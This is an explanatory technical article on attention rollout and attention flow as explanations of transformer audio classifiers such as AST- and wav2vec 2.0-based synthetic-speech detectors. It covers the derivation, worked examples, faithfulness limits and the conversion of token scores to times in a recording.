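# Attention rollout as an explanation of transformer audio classifiers, and its limits

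## How a transformer classifies sound, and what it means to explain its decision

An audio classifier assigns a recording a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The classes may be sound events such as sirens, or the emotions in a voice. A detector of synthetic speech has two classes, bona fide (genuine human speech) and spoof (generated or manipulated speech). Many current classifiers are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. A typical audio transformer has close to a hundred million learned numbers, and its output scores don't show which part of the recording mattered. Attention rollout is one method for recovering that information. It combines the attention weights of all the network's layers into one score for each moment of the recording, or for each patch of its spectrogram. How we can interpret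 these rollout scores depends on the steps between the waveform and the classifier's decision.

### From a recording to tokens

Suppose someone submits a four-second recording, one spoken sentence followed by a short silence, to a detector of synthetic speech. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate in speech research, the waveform is a list of 64,000 numbers. A transformer compares every position in its input with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the input's length, and 64,000 positions would be far too many in practice. The classifier therefore first condenses the waveform into a shorter sequence of vectors. Each vector is called a token and fills one position in the transformer's input.

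*Toward Robust Real-World Audio Deepfake Detection* (Channing, Sock and colleagues, 2024) builds detectors on two architectures, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) and wav2vec 2.0, which make tokens differently.

*AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021) converts the waveform into a mel spectrogram, a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other, where the frequency scale is modelled on human hearing. Every 10 milliseconds, it measures the energy in 128 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, so four seconds of sound become a grid of 128 by 400 cells. It cuts this grid into overlapping squares of 16 by 16 cells, and a learned linear layer turns each square into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. The transformer's operations ignore the order of the tokens, so AST adds to each one a learned vector that encodes the square's position in the grid.

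AST uses square patches because Gong and colleagues start from the weights of a transformer trained on square patches of photographs. When they trained AST from scratch, thin strips covering all frequencies, arranged in order of time, did slightly better, but no image model pretrained with such strips existed. Each AST token therefore covers a short stretch of time and only part of the frequency range.

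AST also places a CLS token (short for "classification") at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no sound, but the classifier bases its decision only on the token's final representation. *SSAST* (2021), a follow-up to AST, explains that this works because training applies the correct labels to the CLS output, so the network learns to gather a summary of the whole clip there. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still uses this design. Its AST branch has 864 patch tokens, one CLS token and six layers, and scores each recording on four classes.

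*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that takes the raw waveform as input instead of a spectrogram. Seven blocks of convolutions (small learned filters that slide along the signal) produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. The four-second recording yields about 200 tokens, in order of time. To supply information about position, the model runs another convolution across 128 neighbouring tokens, or about two and a half seconds, and adds the result to each token. Each token therefore already contains information about its neighbours when it enters the first transformer layer.

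Baevski and colleagues first train the network on unlabelled speech. They hide stretches of the token sequence, and the network has to distinguish the correct speech unit for each hidden position from a set of wrong ones. These discrete units serve only as training targets, and the transformer receives continuous vectors as input. A developer can then fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on labelled examples of a particular task. According to Elabid and Arar's *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), most recent detectors of synthetic speech use wav2vec 2.0 or a similar self-supervised model as their front end.

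The original wav2vec 2.0 has no CLS token, because Baevski and colleagues built it to transcribe speech, a task that needs an output at every time step. To obtain one decision for a whole recording, developers usually pool the final tokens. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, a benchmark for speech models, take the mean of the token vectors over time and pass it to a linear layer. With T tokens and final vectors h₁ to h_T, the pooled vector is

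$$r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

Some systems append the standard deviation over time, which *Extracting speaker and emotion information from self-supervised speech models via channel-wise correlations* (2022) describes as generally helpful for recognising speakers. Yang and colleagues also use a weighted sum of several layers' outputs, since the last layer is not always the best. These choices matter for any explanation based on attention. AST classifies from a single CLS token, so it makes sense to ask which other tokens contributed to it. A mean-pooled model weights every final token equally and has no CLS token whose attention could be examined.

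In both cases, a final linear layer multiplies the CLS or pooled vector by learned weights to produce one number per class. AST then applies a sigmoid function, which maps each number separately to a value between 0 and 1, so one clip can have several labels. When only one class can be correct, classifiers commonly use a softmax instead, which makes the scores sum to 1.

### Inside a layer

Between the tokens and the class scores lies a stack of layers: 12 in AST, and 12 or 24 in wav2vec 2.0, depending on the version. Each layer takes the sequence of token vectors and returns a sequence of the same length, with every vector updated. Information passes between tokens only in the attention heads. Vaswani and colleagues define one head by the formula

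$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V hold these vectors, one row per token, and d is the length of a key vector. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, including its own, to measure how well they match. The softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that sum to one, called attention weights. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights.

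Suppose a token's scaled scores over three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head's output for that token is the sum of the three value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The queries and keys determine the weights, but what each token contributes also depends on its value vector. If the entries of the first value vector are all close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the output despite its weight of 0.67.

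Dividing by √d is meant to help training. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance d, so it tends to be larger in magnitude when d is large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small, which would slow learning.

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different heads can pick up different relations between tokens. The layer then joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix. That matrix can amplify one head's output and suppress another's, so equal attention weights in two heads may not have equal effects. AST has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for every recording. For a ten-second clip, which has roughly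 1,200 tokens, the tables contain about 200 million weights in total. That is too many to inspect one by one, which is a practical reason for wanting a method that condenses them.

Each token's incoming vector also bypasses the heads through the residual connection, and the layer adds the heads' output to it. The token therefore keeps part of its earlier representation. If the heads' output is small compared with the incoming vector, the token's vector hardly changes, whatever the attention weights are.

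Layer normalisation follows the addition. The survey *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023) explains that it scales the values to a similar range, so that they neither explode nor shrink away through a long chain of multiplications. Vaswani and colleagues write the result of each step as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where x is the incoming vector and the sub-layer is either the set of attention heads or the feed-forward network.

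The other half of the layer is the feed-forward network, which applies the same calculation to each token separately and so moves no information between tokens. It expands the token's vector with a linear step (from 768 to 3,072 numbers in the smaller wav2vec 2.0), applies a non-linear function, and returns the vector to its original size with another linear step. In the original transformer, the non-linear function sets negative values to zero. The network can strongly change what a token's vector contains, but the attention weights do not record that change.

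Each layer repeats this process. After the first layer, the vector at a vowel's position already contains information from other positions, and the second layer mixes these vectors again. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), which introduced attention rollout, starts from this observation. In the last layer, a large weight from the CLS token to position 57 applies to the current vector at that position, which may have little to do with the sound that entered there.

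### Ways of scoring the input

An attribution map is a set of scores for how much each part of the input mattered to an output. For sound, it is usually a heat map over the spectrogram or a curve along the time axis. There are three common ways to compute an attribution map.

The explanation method that takes the least computation is reading the attention weights. The network computes them anyway, so one run is enough, and the analyst treats a large weight as a sign of importance. Vaswani and colleagues already suggested that self-attention might make models more interpretable. Attention rollout is a method of this kind because it uses only attention weights.

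A gradient is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value. It measures how fast the score would change if that value changed very slightly. Computing it takes one backward pass through the whole network, including the feed-forward networks. However, the gradient only describes the effect of small changes to the recording, so a cue that has already driven the score close to its maximum can have a gradient near zero.

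Occlusion is closer to an experiment, because the analyst masks part of the input, runs the classifier again and measures how the output changes. For audio, Channing and colleagues compare f(X), the prediction for the full spectrogram X, with f(X ⊙ Mᵢ), the prediction after a mask Mᵢ has blanked region i (⊙ is cell-by-cell multiplication). Abnar and Zuidema used the same method for text, calling it "blank-out" and replacing one word at a time with a placeholder. Occlusion needs a separate run for every region, and its results depend on what fills the gap. Replacing a vowel with silence, for example, adds silence to the recording, and the classifier may respond to that instead of to the missing vowel.

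### Faithfulness and plausibility

The detector labels the four-second recording a spoof, and an attribution map highlights one vowel. A listener plays that vowel, hears a robotic buzz and finds the explanation convincing. But the detector may have relied on the silence after the vowel.

This is a realistic worry. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021), Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues examined ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech for training detectors. The genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, because speech synthesis systems usually produce none there. A small network given only the length of each recording's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1%, where guessing gives 50%. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses spoofs as often as it rejects genuine speech.)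 Elabid and Arar found the same dependence with WavLM, a transformer related to wav2vec 2.0. They trained small classifiers on the output of each layer, and cutting the silence from the test recordings alone raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. A detector trained on such data could well treat a short final silence as evidence of a spoof, whatever the vowel sounds like.

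*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In testable terms, a faithful explanation shows what the model's output depends on. The map that highlights the vowel is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model's decision depended on the silence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this combination may be the worst one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A forensic analyst who showed a court a heat map of a disputed recording would put the court in a similar position.

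A listener's agreement therefore cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They reject human-made labels as a test of faithfulness for the same reason, since such labels record what the model should have used. For audio, this rules out having an expert mark the artefacts in a spoofed recording and counting how many of them a map highlights. If the detector works from silence, a faithful map would score poorly.

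Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others. One can test this claim, for instance by removing the parts ranked highest. The claim also depends on the parts contributing independently of each other. Sound can easily violate this assumption, because a pause may count as suspicious only in combination with the syllable before it. Partly for such reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they call for judging how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

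We therefore need to know how far an attention rollout map shows which sounds a classifier's decision depends on. In the buzzing vowel example, a faithful map would have to let us predict whether cleaning up the vowel changes the score, and whether lengthening the silence does.

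## How attention rollout combines the layers

Because each layer mixes the token vectors again, a weight on position j is a weight on input j only in the first layer.

In a six-layer text classifier that Abnar and Zuidema trained, different positions had visibly different attention patterns in the first couple of layers. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform, even for a sentence that the model classified correctly. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that vectors in the higher layers have absorbed so much context that they may all carry similar information. Nearly uniform weights in the last layer therefore don't mean that every input token mattered equally. Attention rollout is meant to convert weights on positions back into weights on input tokens by accounting for the mixing in all the layers below.

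### Deriving the formula

Take the attention weights of layer l, averaged over its heads, and arrange them in a matrix W_l whose row i holds the weights that token i gives to every token. Each row sums to 1. Let X_{l−1} hold the token vectors that enter the layer, one per row. If the heads did nothing but average these vectors, their output would be W_l X_{l−1}. The residual connection adds the incoming vectors to this output:

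$$X_l = X_{l-1} + W_l X_{l-1} = (W_l + I)\,X_{l-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and so returns each token's vector unchanged. The rows of W_l + I sum to 2, and Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to turn its entries back into proportions:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I$$

Row i of A_l estimates how much of token i's new vector comes from each position one layer down. The estimate always attributes at least half to the token's own position. It is rough because the derivation leaves out the value matrices, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. The equal split between the heads and the residual connection is also a convention, since the formula does not take into account the relative sizes of the two contributions.

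To cover the whole stack, rollout applies these matrices one after another. It starts from R_0 = I, because before the first layer each position contains only its own token, and then computes

$$R_l = A_l R_{l-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad R_L = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

for a model with L layers. Entry (i, j) of R_L is the estimated share of input token j in the final vector at position i. If the classifier decides from a CLS token, the CLS row of R_L is the attribution map.

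Each entry is also a sum over paths. Abnar and Zuidema treat the tokens of every layer as nodes in a graph, with edges from each node to all the nodes one layer down. The weight of an edge is the proportion of information that passes along it, and the weight of a path is the product of its edge weights. Rollout adds up the weights of all the paths between two nodes:

$$R_L(i,j)=\sum_{k_1,\dots,k_{L-1}} A_L(i,k_{L-1})\cdots A_2(k_2,k_1)\,A_1(k_1,j)$$

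A four-second recording has 200 tokens, so in a 12-layer model about 2 × 10²⁵ paths connect any one input token to a given position in the last layer. Matrix multiplication sums over these paths without listing them.

Every row of every A_l sums to 1, so every row of R_L does too. This point is in the documentation for PyHealth, a Python library for health-care models that includes rollout. A recording of pure silence gets scores that add up to 1, and so does a spoofed sentence. The scores can rank the parts of one recording, but they don't measure how much evidence the recording contains.

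The formula also has no term for the target class, so a detector's rollout map is the same whether the analyst wants to explain the bona fide score or the spoof score. PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class for compatibility with the library's class-specific methods, but it has no effect on the result.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens: CLS, a slice of a vowel (a) and a slice of the silence after it (b). Its head-averaged attention weights, with rows and columns in the order CLS, a, b, are

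$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0&0.4&0.6\\0&0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Layer 2 on its own shows CLS giving the silence at b three times as much weight as the vowel at a, 0.6 against 0.2. But in layer 1, the token at b gave 0.9 of its attention to a, so the vector that CLS reads at b in layer 2 already contains a good deal of information from the vowel.

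Mixing each matrix with the identity gives

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0&0.7&0.3\\0&0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.1&0.3\\0.1&0.6&0.3\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout then uses the CLS row of A₂ to weight the three rows of A₁:

$$0.6\,(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)+0.1\,(0,\,0.7,\,0.3)+0.3\,(0,\,0.45,\,0.55)=(0.36,\,0.385,\,0.255)$$

The vowel now scores higher than the silence. Its score of 0.385 is the sum of three paths: 0.18 through CLS, 0.07 through a and 0.135 through b. The largest part comes from CLS attending to the vowel in layer 1 and retaining that information. The first entry, 0.36, is the score of the CLS token itself, which doesn't correspond to any sound.

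Two small changes to the calculation, leaving out the identity and multiplying the layers in reverse order, give quite different maps:

| Calculation | CLS | a (vowel) | b (silence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 weights alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout, A₂A₁ | 0.36 | 0.385 | 0.255 |
| Without the identity, W₂W₁ | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Reverse order, A₁A₂ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Multiplying out the brackets shows where the differences come from:

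$$(0.5W_2+0.5I)(0.5W_1+0.5I)=0.25\,(W_2W_1+W_2+W_1+I)$$

Two-layer rollout is thus an average of four maps: attention through both layers, attention in layer 2 only, attention in layer 1 only, and no attention at all. Without the identity matrix, only W₂W₁ remains. The token at b then keeps only 0.1 of itself after layer 1, so most of CLS's 0.6 weight on b passes to the vowel, which ends up with 0.74. This calculation would suit a network without residual connections, but in a network that has them, it exaggerates how much a single layer replaces each token's content.

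Reversing the order changes only one of the four terms, from W₂W₁ to W₁W₂, but in this example that is enough to put the silence ahead again. The reversed product treats layer 2 as though it came first. This mistake is easy to make because the correct order depends on how the software stores the weights. Each later layer goes on the left of the product when the rows are queries, as they are here, and on the right when the columns are queries. The faulty version runs without an error message and its rows still sum to 1, so checking the sums won't reveal the mistake. A developer can catch both errors by running the code on matrices small enough to multiply by hand.

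### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same graph but treats each entry of A_l as a capacity, where rollout treats it as a proportion. For each input token, attention flow computes the largest amount that could travel between that token and the final CLS node. No edge may carry more than its capacity, and every node in between must pass on exactly as much as it receives. This is a maximum flow problem, for which standard algorithms exist.

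A path can carry no more than its smallest edge capacity. In the example, the path from CLS to the vowel through b has capacities of 0.3 and 0.45, so its flow is 0.3, whereas rollout multiplies the two numbers and gets 0.135. The paths through CLS and a can carry another 0.3 and 0.1, which brings the vowel to 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the silence and 0.6 for CLS. Like rollout, flow ranks the vowel above the silence, but by a slightly smaller ratio. With only two layers, the paths between CLS and an input token share no edges, so their flows add up. In deeper networks the paths share edges, and adding their flows could exceed an edge's capacity, so the method needs a maximum flow algorithm.

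The three flow scores sum to 1.8 because attention flow computes each token's score as if the other tokens weren't using the edges. In Abnar and Zuidema's examples, flow spread its scores over a set of strongly attended tokens, while rollout gave more focused maps. They call rollout the stricter method but found no gain in accuracy from this.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that flow has a firmer theoretical basis than rollout, because attention flows are Shapley values and rollout scores cannot be. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's fair share of what a group earns together. It is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the group could assemble. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two players with identical effects get equal shares. For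 attention flow, the players are tokens from one layer, and the payoff is the total flow.

Their proof requires that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues gave a counterexample in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022). Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 into the same node, but the node can pass on only 0.5 in total. The amount the second token adds then depends on whether the first is already using that capacity.

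In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) further objected that a maximum flow problem often has many equally good solutions. In the three-token example, solving for the flow from CLS to all the inputs at once always gives a total of 1, but the vowel's part of it can be anything from 0 to 0.7. Solving for each token separately, as Metzger and colleagues do, avoids this problem because all maximum flows for a given token have the same size, even when their routes differ.

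Metzger and colleagues also offered a replacement proof. They define the payoff of a group of tokens as the sum of the tokens' separate flows, which makes each flow a Shapley value by construction. They call the result trivial, and it gives no reason to prefer flow, because the same definition would turn any fixed list of scores, including rollout's, into Shapley values. The payoff in all these arguments is an amount of attention flow, not the classifier's score, so a forensic analyst couldn't use even a flawless proof to learn whether removing the vowel changes the verdict.

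### What the calculation costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as O(d n²) and that of flow as O(d² n⁴), where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. The rollout figure fits computing a single output row. For the CLS token, one multiplies the CLS row of A_L by A_{L−1}, then multiplies the result by A_{L−2}, and so on down to A₁. Each step takes n² multiplications, which makes roughly 17 million for a ten-second clip in AST, with about 1,200 tokens and 12 layers.

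Multiplying whole matrices takes about n³ multiplications per layer with the ordinary method, or roughly 21 billion for the same clip. PyHealth's code does this and then reads out the CLS row. A current graphics processor can still do it in a fraction of a second. One advantage of the full product is that a program can update it as each layer finishes. The shorter calculation starts at the last layer, so the program has to keep the matrices of all the other layers until then.

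Rollout takes little enough compute to serve as a training signal. *SWAM* (2026) describes an image transformer that merges less important patches in three stages, reducing 196 patches to 100. The model uses rollout scores to train the module that predicts patch importance at the first stage.

For flow, d² n⁴ comes to about 3 × 10¹⁴ on the AST clip. This figure bounds how the computation grows and doesn't count actual steps, but it explains why long recordings are a problem for the method. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or averaging some of the inner layers, or by grouping tokens. For sound, grouping could mean merging neighbouring frames, which would make the map coarser. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that their own flow method had a running time comparable to that of other explanation methods on text. They still list the growth of its running time with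 the number of tokens as their main limitation, and add that one generally can't solve such optimisation problems in parallel.

### Pooling the heads and discarding low weights

Rollout needs one matrix per layer, but each layer has several heads, each with its own attention matrix. Abnar and Zuidema average these matrices for simplicity. To examine a single head, they keep it separate in the layer of interest and pool the heads in all the layers below, because the network mixes the heads' outputs before passing them to the next layer.

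Later work on images often uses something other than the mean. *GMAR* (2025) gives the usual objection that some heads pick up information critical to the task while others pick up redundant patterns, so averaging dilutes the important heads. The common alternatives are to take the maximum or minimum over the heads. Suppose one head gives three tokens the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The mean is (0.45, 0.1, 0.45). The maximum, (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), keeps every token that at least one head attends to strongly. The minimum is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) because it keeps only tokens that both heads attend to strongly, and there are none here.

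When the heads are pooled by maximum or minimum, the rows no longer sum to 1, but to 1.7 and 0.3 in this case. If the analyst adds half the identity as usual and then rescales the rows, the identity makes up 50% of the row under the mean, 37% under the maximum and 77% under the minimum. The choice of pooling therefore also changes how much of its earlier content each token supposedly keeps.

*Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (2023) compared all three ways of combining the heads. Averaging highlighted the entire image, so the study chose the maximum, which gave explanations of comparable quality with much less clutter. Other variants treat the heads individually. *There is More to Attention* (2025) carries each head separately through the layers and keeps only the values that stand out from that head's mean, using a threshold based on the standard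 deviation. For video, *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the visual tokens.

A widely used program by Gildenblat, published in 2020, can combine attention heads by their mean, maximum or minimum, and can discard a chosen fraction of the lowest weights. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used it with a discard ratio of 0.8, which removes the lowest 80%. The study also reran Gildenblat's example image and found that the map was hard to interpret with plain averaging but crisp with 90% of the weights discarded.

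The three-token example shows the same effect. If we set every attention weight below 0.3 to zero, mix in the identity and rescale the rows, the vowel's score rises from 0.385 to about 0.41 and the silence's score falls from 0.255 to about 0.20. The ratio between them grows from 1.5 to about 2.1, although the model hasn't changed. Viewers find a crisp map more plausible, but the crispness may come from the discard ratio. Two studies that both report "attention rollout" can produce different maps from the same network, so a reader needs to know how each study pooled its heads and which weights it discarded.

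### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested their methods on text. Their main task was to predict whether the next verb in an English sentence should be singular or plural, given the words before it. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, a model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". They trained a transformer with six layers, eight heads per layer and a CLS token, and it reached 96% accuracy.

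For 2,000 test sentences they then computed importance scores by blank-out, their word-by-word form of occlusion. They compared these scores with the attention-based ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the tokens identically and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The mean correlations, for attention traced from the CLS token at three of the six layers, were:

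| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, which feeds the classifier, rollout and flow agreed with blank-out far better than raw attention did, with a correlation of 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for raw attention. This is the paper's main evidence for combining the layers. However, raw attention in the first layer alone reached 0.69, so on this task an analyst could have ignored the other five layers and done about as well. The last-layer correlations also varied widely between sentences, with a reported spread of 0.24 for rollout and 0.39 for raw attention.

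Rollout's low score in layer 1 is probably an artefact. There, rollout differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises the CLS token's own score without changing the order of the words. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must then come from CLS's rank, which suggests that in short sentences the comparison depends heavily on whether one counts CLS.

Rollout and flow had a smaller advantage over raw attention on the same task when the methods were compared with input gradients. The last-layer correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The advantage nearly vanished on a second model, a version of the language model DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences. On 100 samples, all three methods correlated very weakly with input gradients in the last layer, at 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. If the reported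 spread of about 0.2 is a standard deviation, each mean has a standard error of about 0.02, and differences this small could well be noise.

Results on individual sentences were also mixed. In one sentence that the verb model classified correctly, rollout and flow both gave high scores to "article", the subject of the verb, but also to "systems", a plural noun that should not affect the verb. In another test, the language model BERT had to fill in a missing pronoun, and the researchers checked whether the attention scores pointed to the person its prediction implied. Both methods' scores did for "The author talked to Sara about [his/her] book", but only flow's did for "Mary convinced John of [his/her] love".

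Abnar and Zuidema advise interpreting the scores cautiously, because approximating the flow of information with attention weights takes "many simplifying assumptions". They also limit their analysis to encoders, in which every token can attend to every other. In a decoder, where tokens attend only to earlier ones, both methods would be biased towards the start of the sequence unless corrected. AST and wav2vec 2.0 are encoders, so this bias doesn't affect them.

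A later comparison was less favourable to rollout. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked between 10% and 90% of the tokens in each text, starting with those that a method scored highest, and averaged the drop in the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop means that the output depended more on the tokens the method scored highest. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of five datasets. On Yelp reviews, for example, its average drop was 0.260, against 0.383 for raw attention. Flow beat rollout on the same four datasets. Rollout did better than raw attention only on the IMDB film reviews, with 0.354 against 0.329. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht were promoting a method of their own, but they had no obvious reason to favour one of these baselines over another. An analyst therefore cannot assume that the advantage rollout showed over last-layer attention on verb number in 2020 will hold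 for a new model and task.

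## From token scores to moments in a recording

Rollout returns one score per token position, but a forensic analyst needs to know which moment of the recording to play back. Converting positions to times takes simple arithmetic, but the calculation depends on how the classifier made its tokens. A mistake can shift the highlighted moment by more than a second without warning.

### AST: from patches to a time curve

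Gong and colleagues let AST's 16-by-16 patches overlap by 6 cells in both time and frequency, so the stride, the distance from the start of one patch to the start of the next, is 10 cells.

Gong and colleagues give three different patch counts for a ten-second clip. Their formula, N = 12⌈(100t − 16)/10⌉ for t seconds, yields 1,188. Their explanation of the position vectors uses 12 × 100, or 1,200, and their results table lists 1,212. The last figure agrees with the software. Tomatis (2025), in *Can you hear what I’ve learned?*, a master's thesis, inspected the AST code and found that it pads or cuts every spectrogram to 1,024 frames of 10 milliseconds each. The count is then

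$$\left(\left\lfloor\frac{128-16}{10}\right\rfloor+1\right)\times\left(\left\lfloor\frac{1024-16}{10}\right\rfloor+1\right)=12\times101=1212$$

where the first factor counts the patches from the lowest frequency to the highest and the second counts the columns along the time axis. Gong and colleagues also trained versions with less overlap, and all their patch counts fit a spectrogram of 1,024 frames:

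| Overlap | Stride | Bands × columns | Patches | Time between columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 8 × 64 | 512 | 160 ms |
| 2 | 14 | 9 × 73 | 657 | 140 ms |
| 4 | 12 | 10 × 85 | 850 | 120 ms |
| 6 | 10 | 12 × 101 | 1,212 | 100 ms |

An analyst has to check what patch stride a classifier uses. *Evaluating CNN with Stacked Feature Representations and Audio Spectrogram Transformer Models* (2026) cuts its spectrograms without overlap. *Synthesizer Sound Matching Using Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2024) gives a stride of 6 for its AST-based model, which may be a deliberate change or a confusion with AST's overlap of 6. If someone assumed a stride of 6 for a model whose stride is 10, a sound at 5 seconds would appear on the map at 3 seconds.

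The sequence can contain a second special token besides the CLS token, because DeiT, the image model that supplied AST's starting weights, also has a distillation token from being trained partly on another network's predictions. Gong and colleagues write that they average the two into a single CLS token, but in the code that Tomatis describes, both tokens pass through all 12 layers and the classifier averages them only at the end. The rollout matrix then has 1,214 rows and columns. The analyst should average the rows of the two special tokens, since the classifier averages their final vectors, and drop their two columns, which don't correspond to any time in the recording. In the earlier two-layer example, dropping the CLS token's own score of 0.36 and rescaling the rest leaves 0.60 for the vowel and 0.40 for the silence.

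The remaining 1,212 scores go back into a grid with 12 rows and 101 columns. If the software lists the patches band by band, the first 101 tokens run through the whole clip at the lowest frequencies, and the next token jumps back to the start of the clip, one band higher. A program that reads the tokens as a time series would then place sounds from the same instant far apart.

To get a time curve from the grid G, we add up each column:

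$$s_t=\sum_{f=1}^{12}G_{f,t}$$

Summing each column discards the frequency information. Suppose all 12 patches in one column score 0.002, while another column has one patch at 0.013 and eleven at 0.001. Both columns sum to 0.024, although the first pattern would suit a broad hiss and the second a narrow whistle. Taking the maximum of each column would favour the whistle. Analysts who publish a time curve should therefore say how they pooled the scores, and it's usually worth showing the full grid as well.

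### wav2vec 2.0: from token number to time stamp

In wav2vec 2.0, the convolutional layers at the front determine the time between tokens. Baevski and colleagues give the layers' strides as 5, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which multiply to 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds.

The stretch of sound that one token covers, its receptive field, is slightly longer. The filters in the seven layers are 10, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 positions wide. Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it:

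$$1+9+2\cdot5+2\cdot10+2\cdot20+2\cdot40+1\cdot80+1\cdot160=400$$

Each token therefore covers 400 samples, or 25 milliseconds, and shares 5 milliseconds with the next one. Counting from zero, token n covers samples 320n to 320n + 399. Suppose token 150 has the highest score in our four-second recording. It starts at sample 48,000, so it covers the sound from 3.000 to 3.025 seconds. The whole recording has 199 tokens, because a 200th would run past the end.

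*Automatic recognition of suprasegmentals in speech* (2021) describes wav2vec 2.0 as producing a representation every 25 milliseconds, but that is the length of the receptive field, not the step between representations. Using 25 milliseconds as the step would place token 150 at 3.75 seconds, perhaps in the silence after the sentence instead of in the vowel.

These tokens have no frequency axis. The front end computes 512 values for each time step, and some may well respond to particular frequencies, but they all belong to the same token. An attention weight applies to the whole token, so rollout can't divide its score between a low hum and a high hiss that occur together. An analyst can draw the resulting curve under a spectrogram but has no basis for shading one frequency band. Channing and colleagues want an explanation of a synthetic speech detector to be specific to the recording, to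 point to a time, and to identify the feature that sounds unnatural, such as an odd resonance. A wav2vec 2.0 map can meet at most the first two requirements.

### Choosing a row when there is no CLS token

For a wav2vec 2.0 classifier that averages its final vectors, the rollout matrix has no CLS row. Code written for models with a CLS token usually reads the first row, which here belongs to the first 25 milliseconds of the recording, and the resulting map still looks ordinary. Channing and colleagues plot the attention of a CLS token for their wav2vec 2.0 detector. The original model has no such token, so anyone repeating the analysis must first find out which position served as one.

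For a classifier that averages over time, the natural choice is to average the rows. Rollout approximates the final vector at position t as a mixture of the input tokens x_j, with the shares R_L(t, j). Averaging over the T positions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t\;\approx\;\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_L(t,j)\right)x_j$$

The bracketed term is the mean of column j, which becomes the score of token j. If the classifier uses a learned mixture of several layers' outputs, as in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the same reasoning suggests computing rollout up to each of those layers and mixing the results with the same weights.

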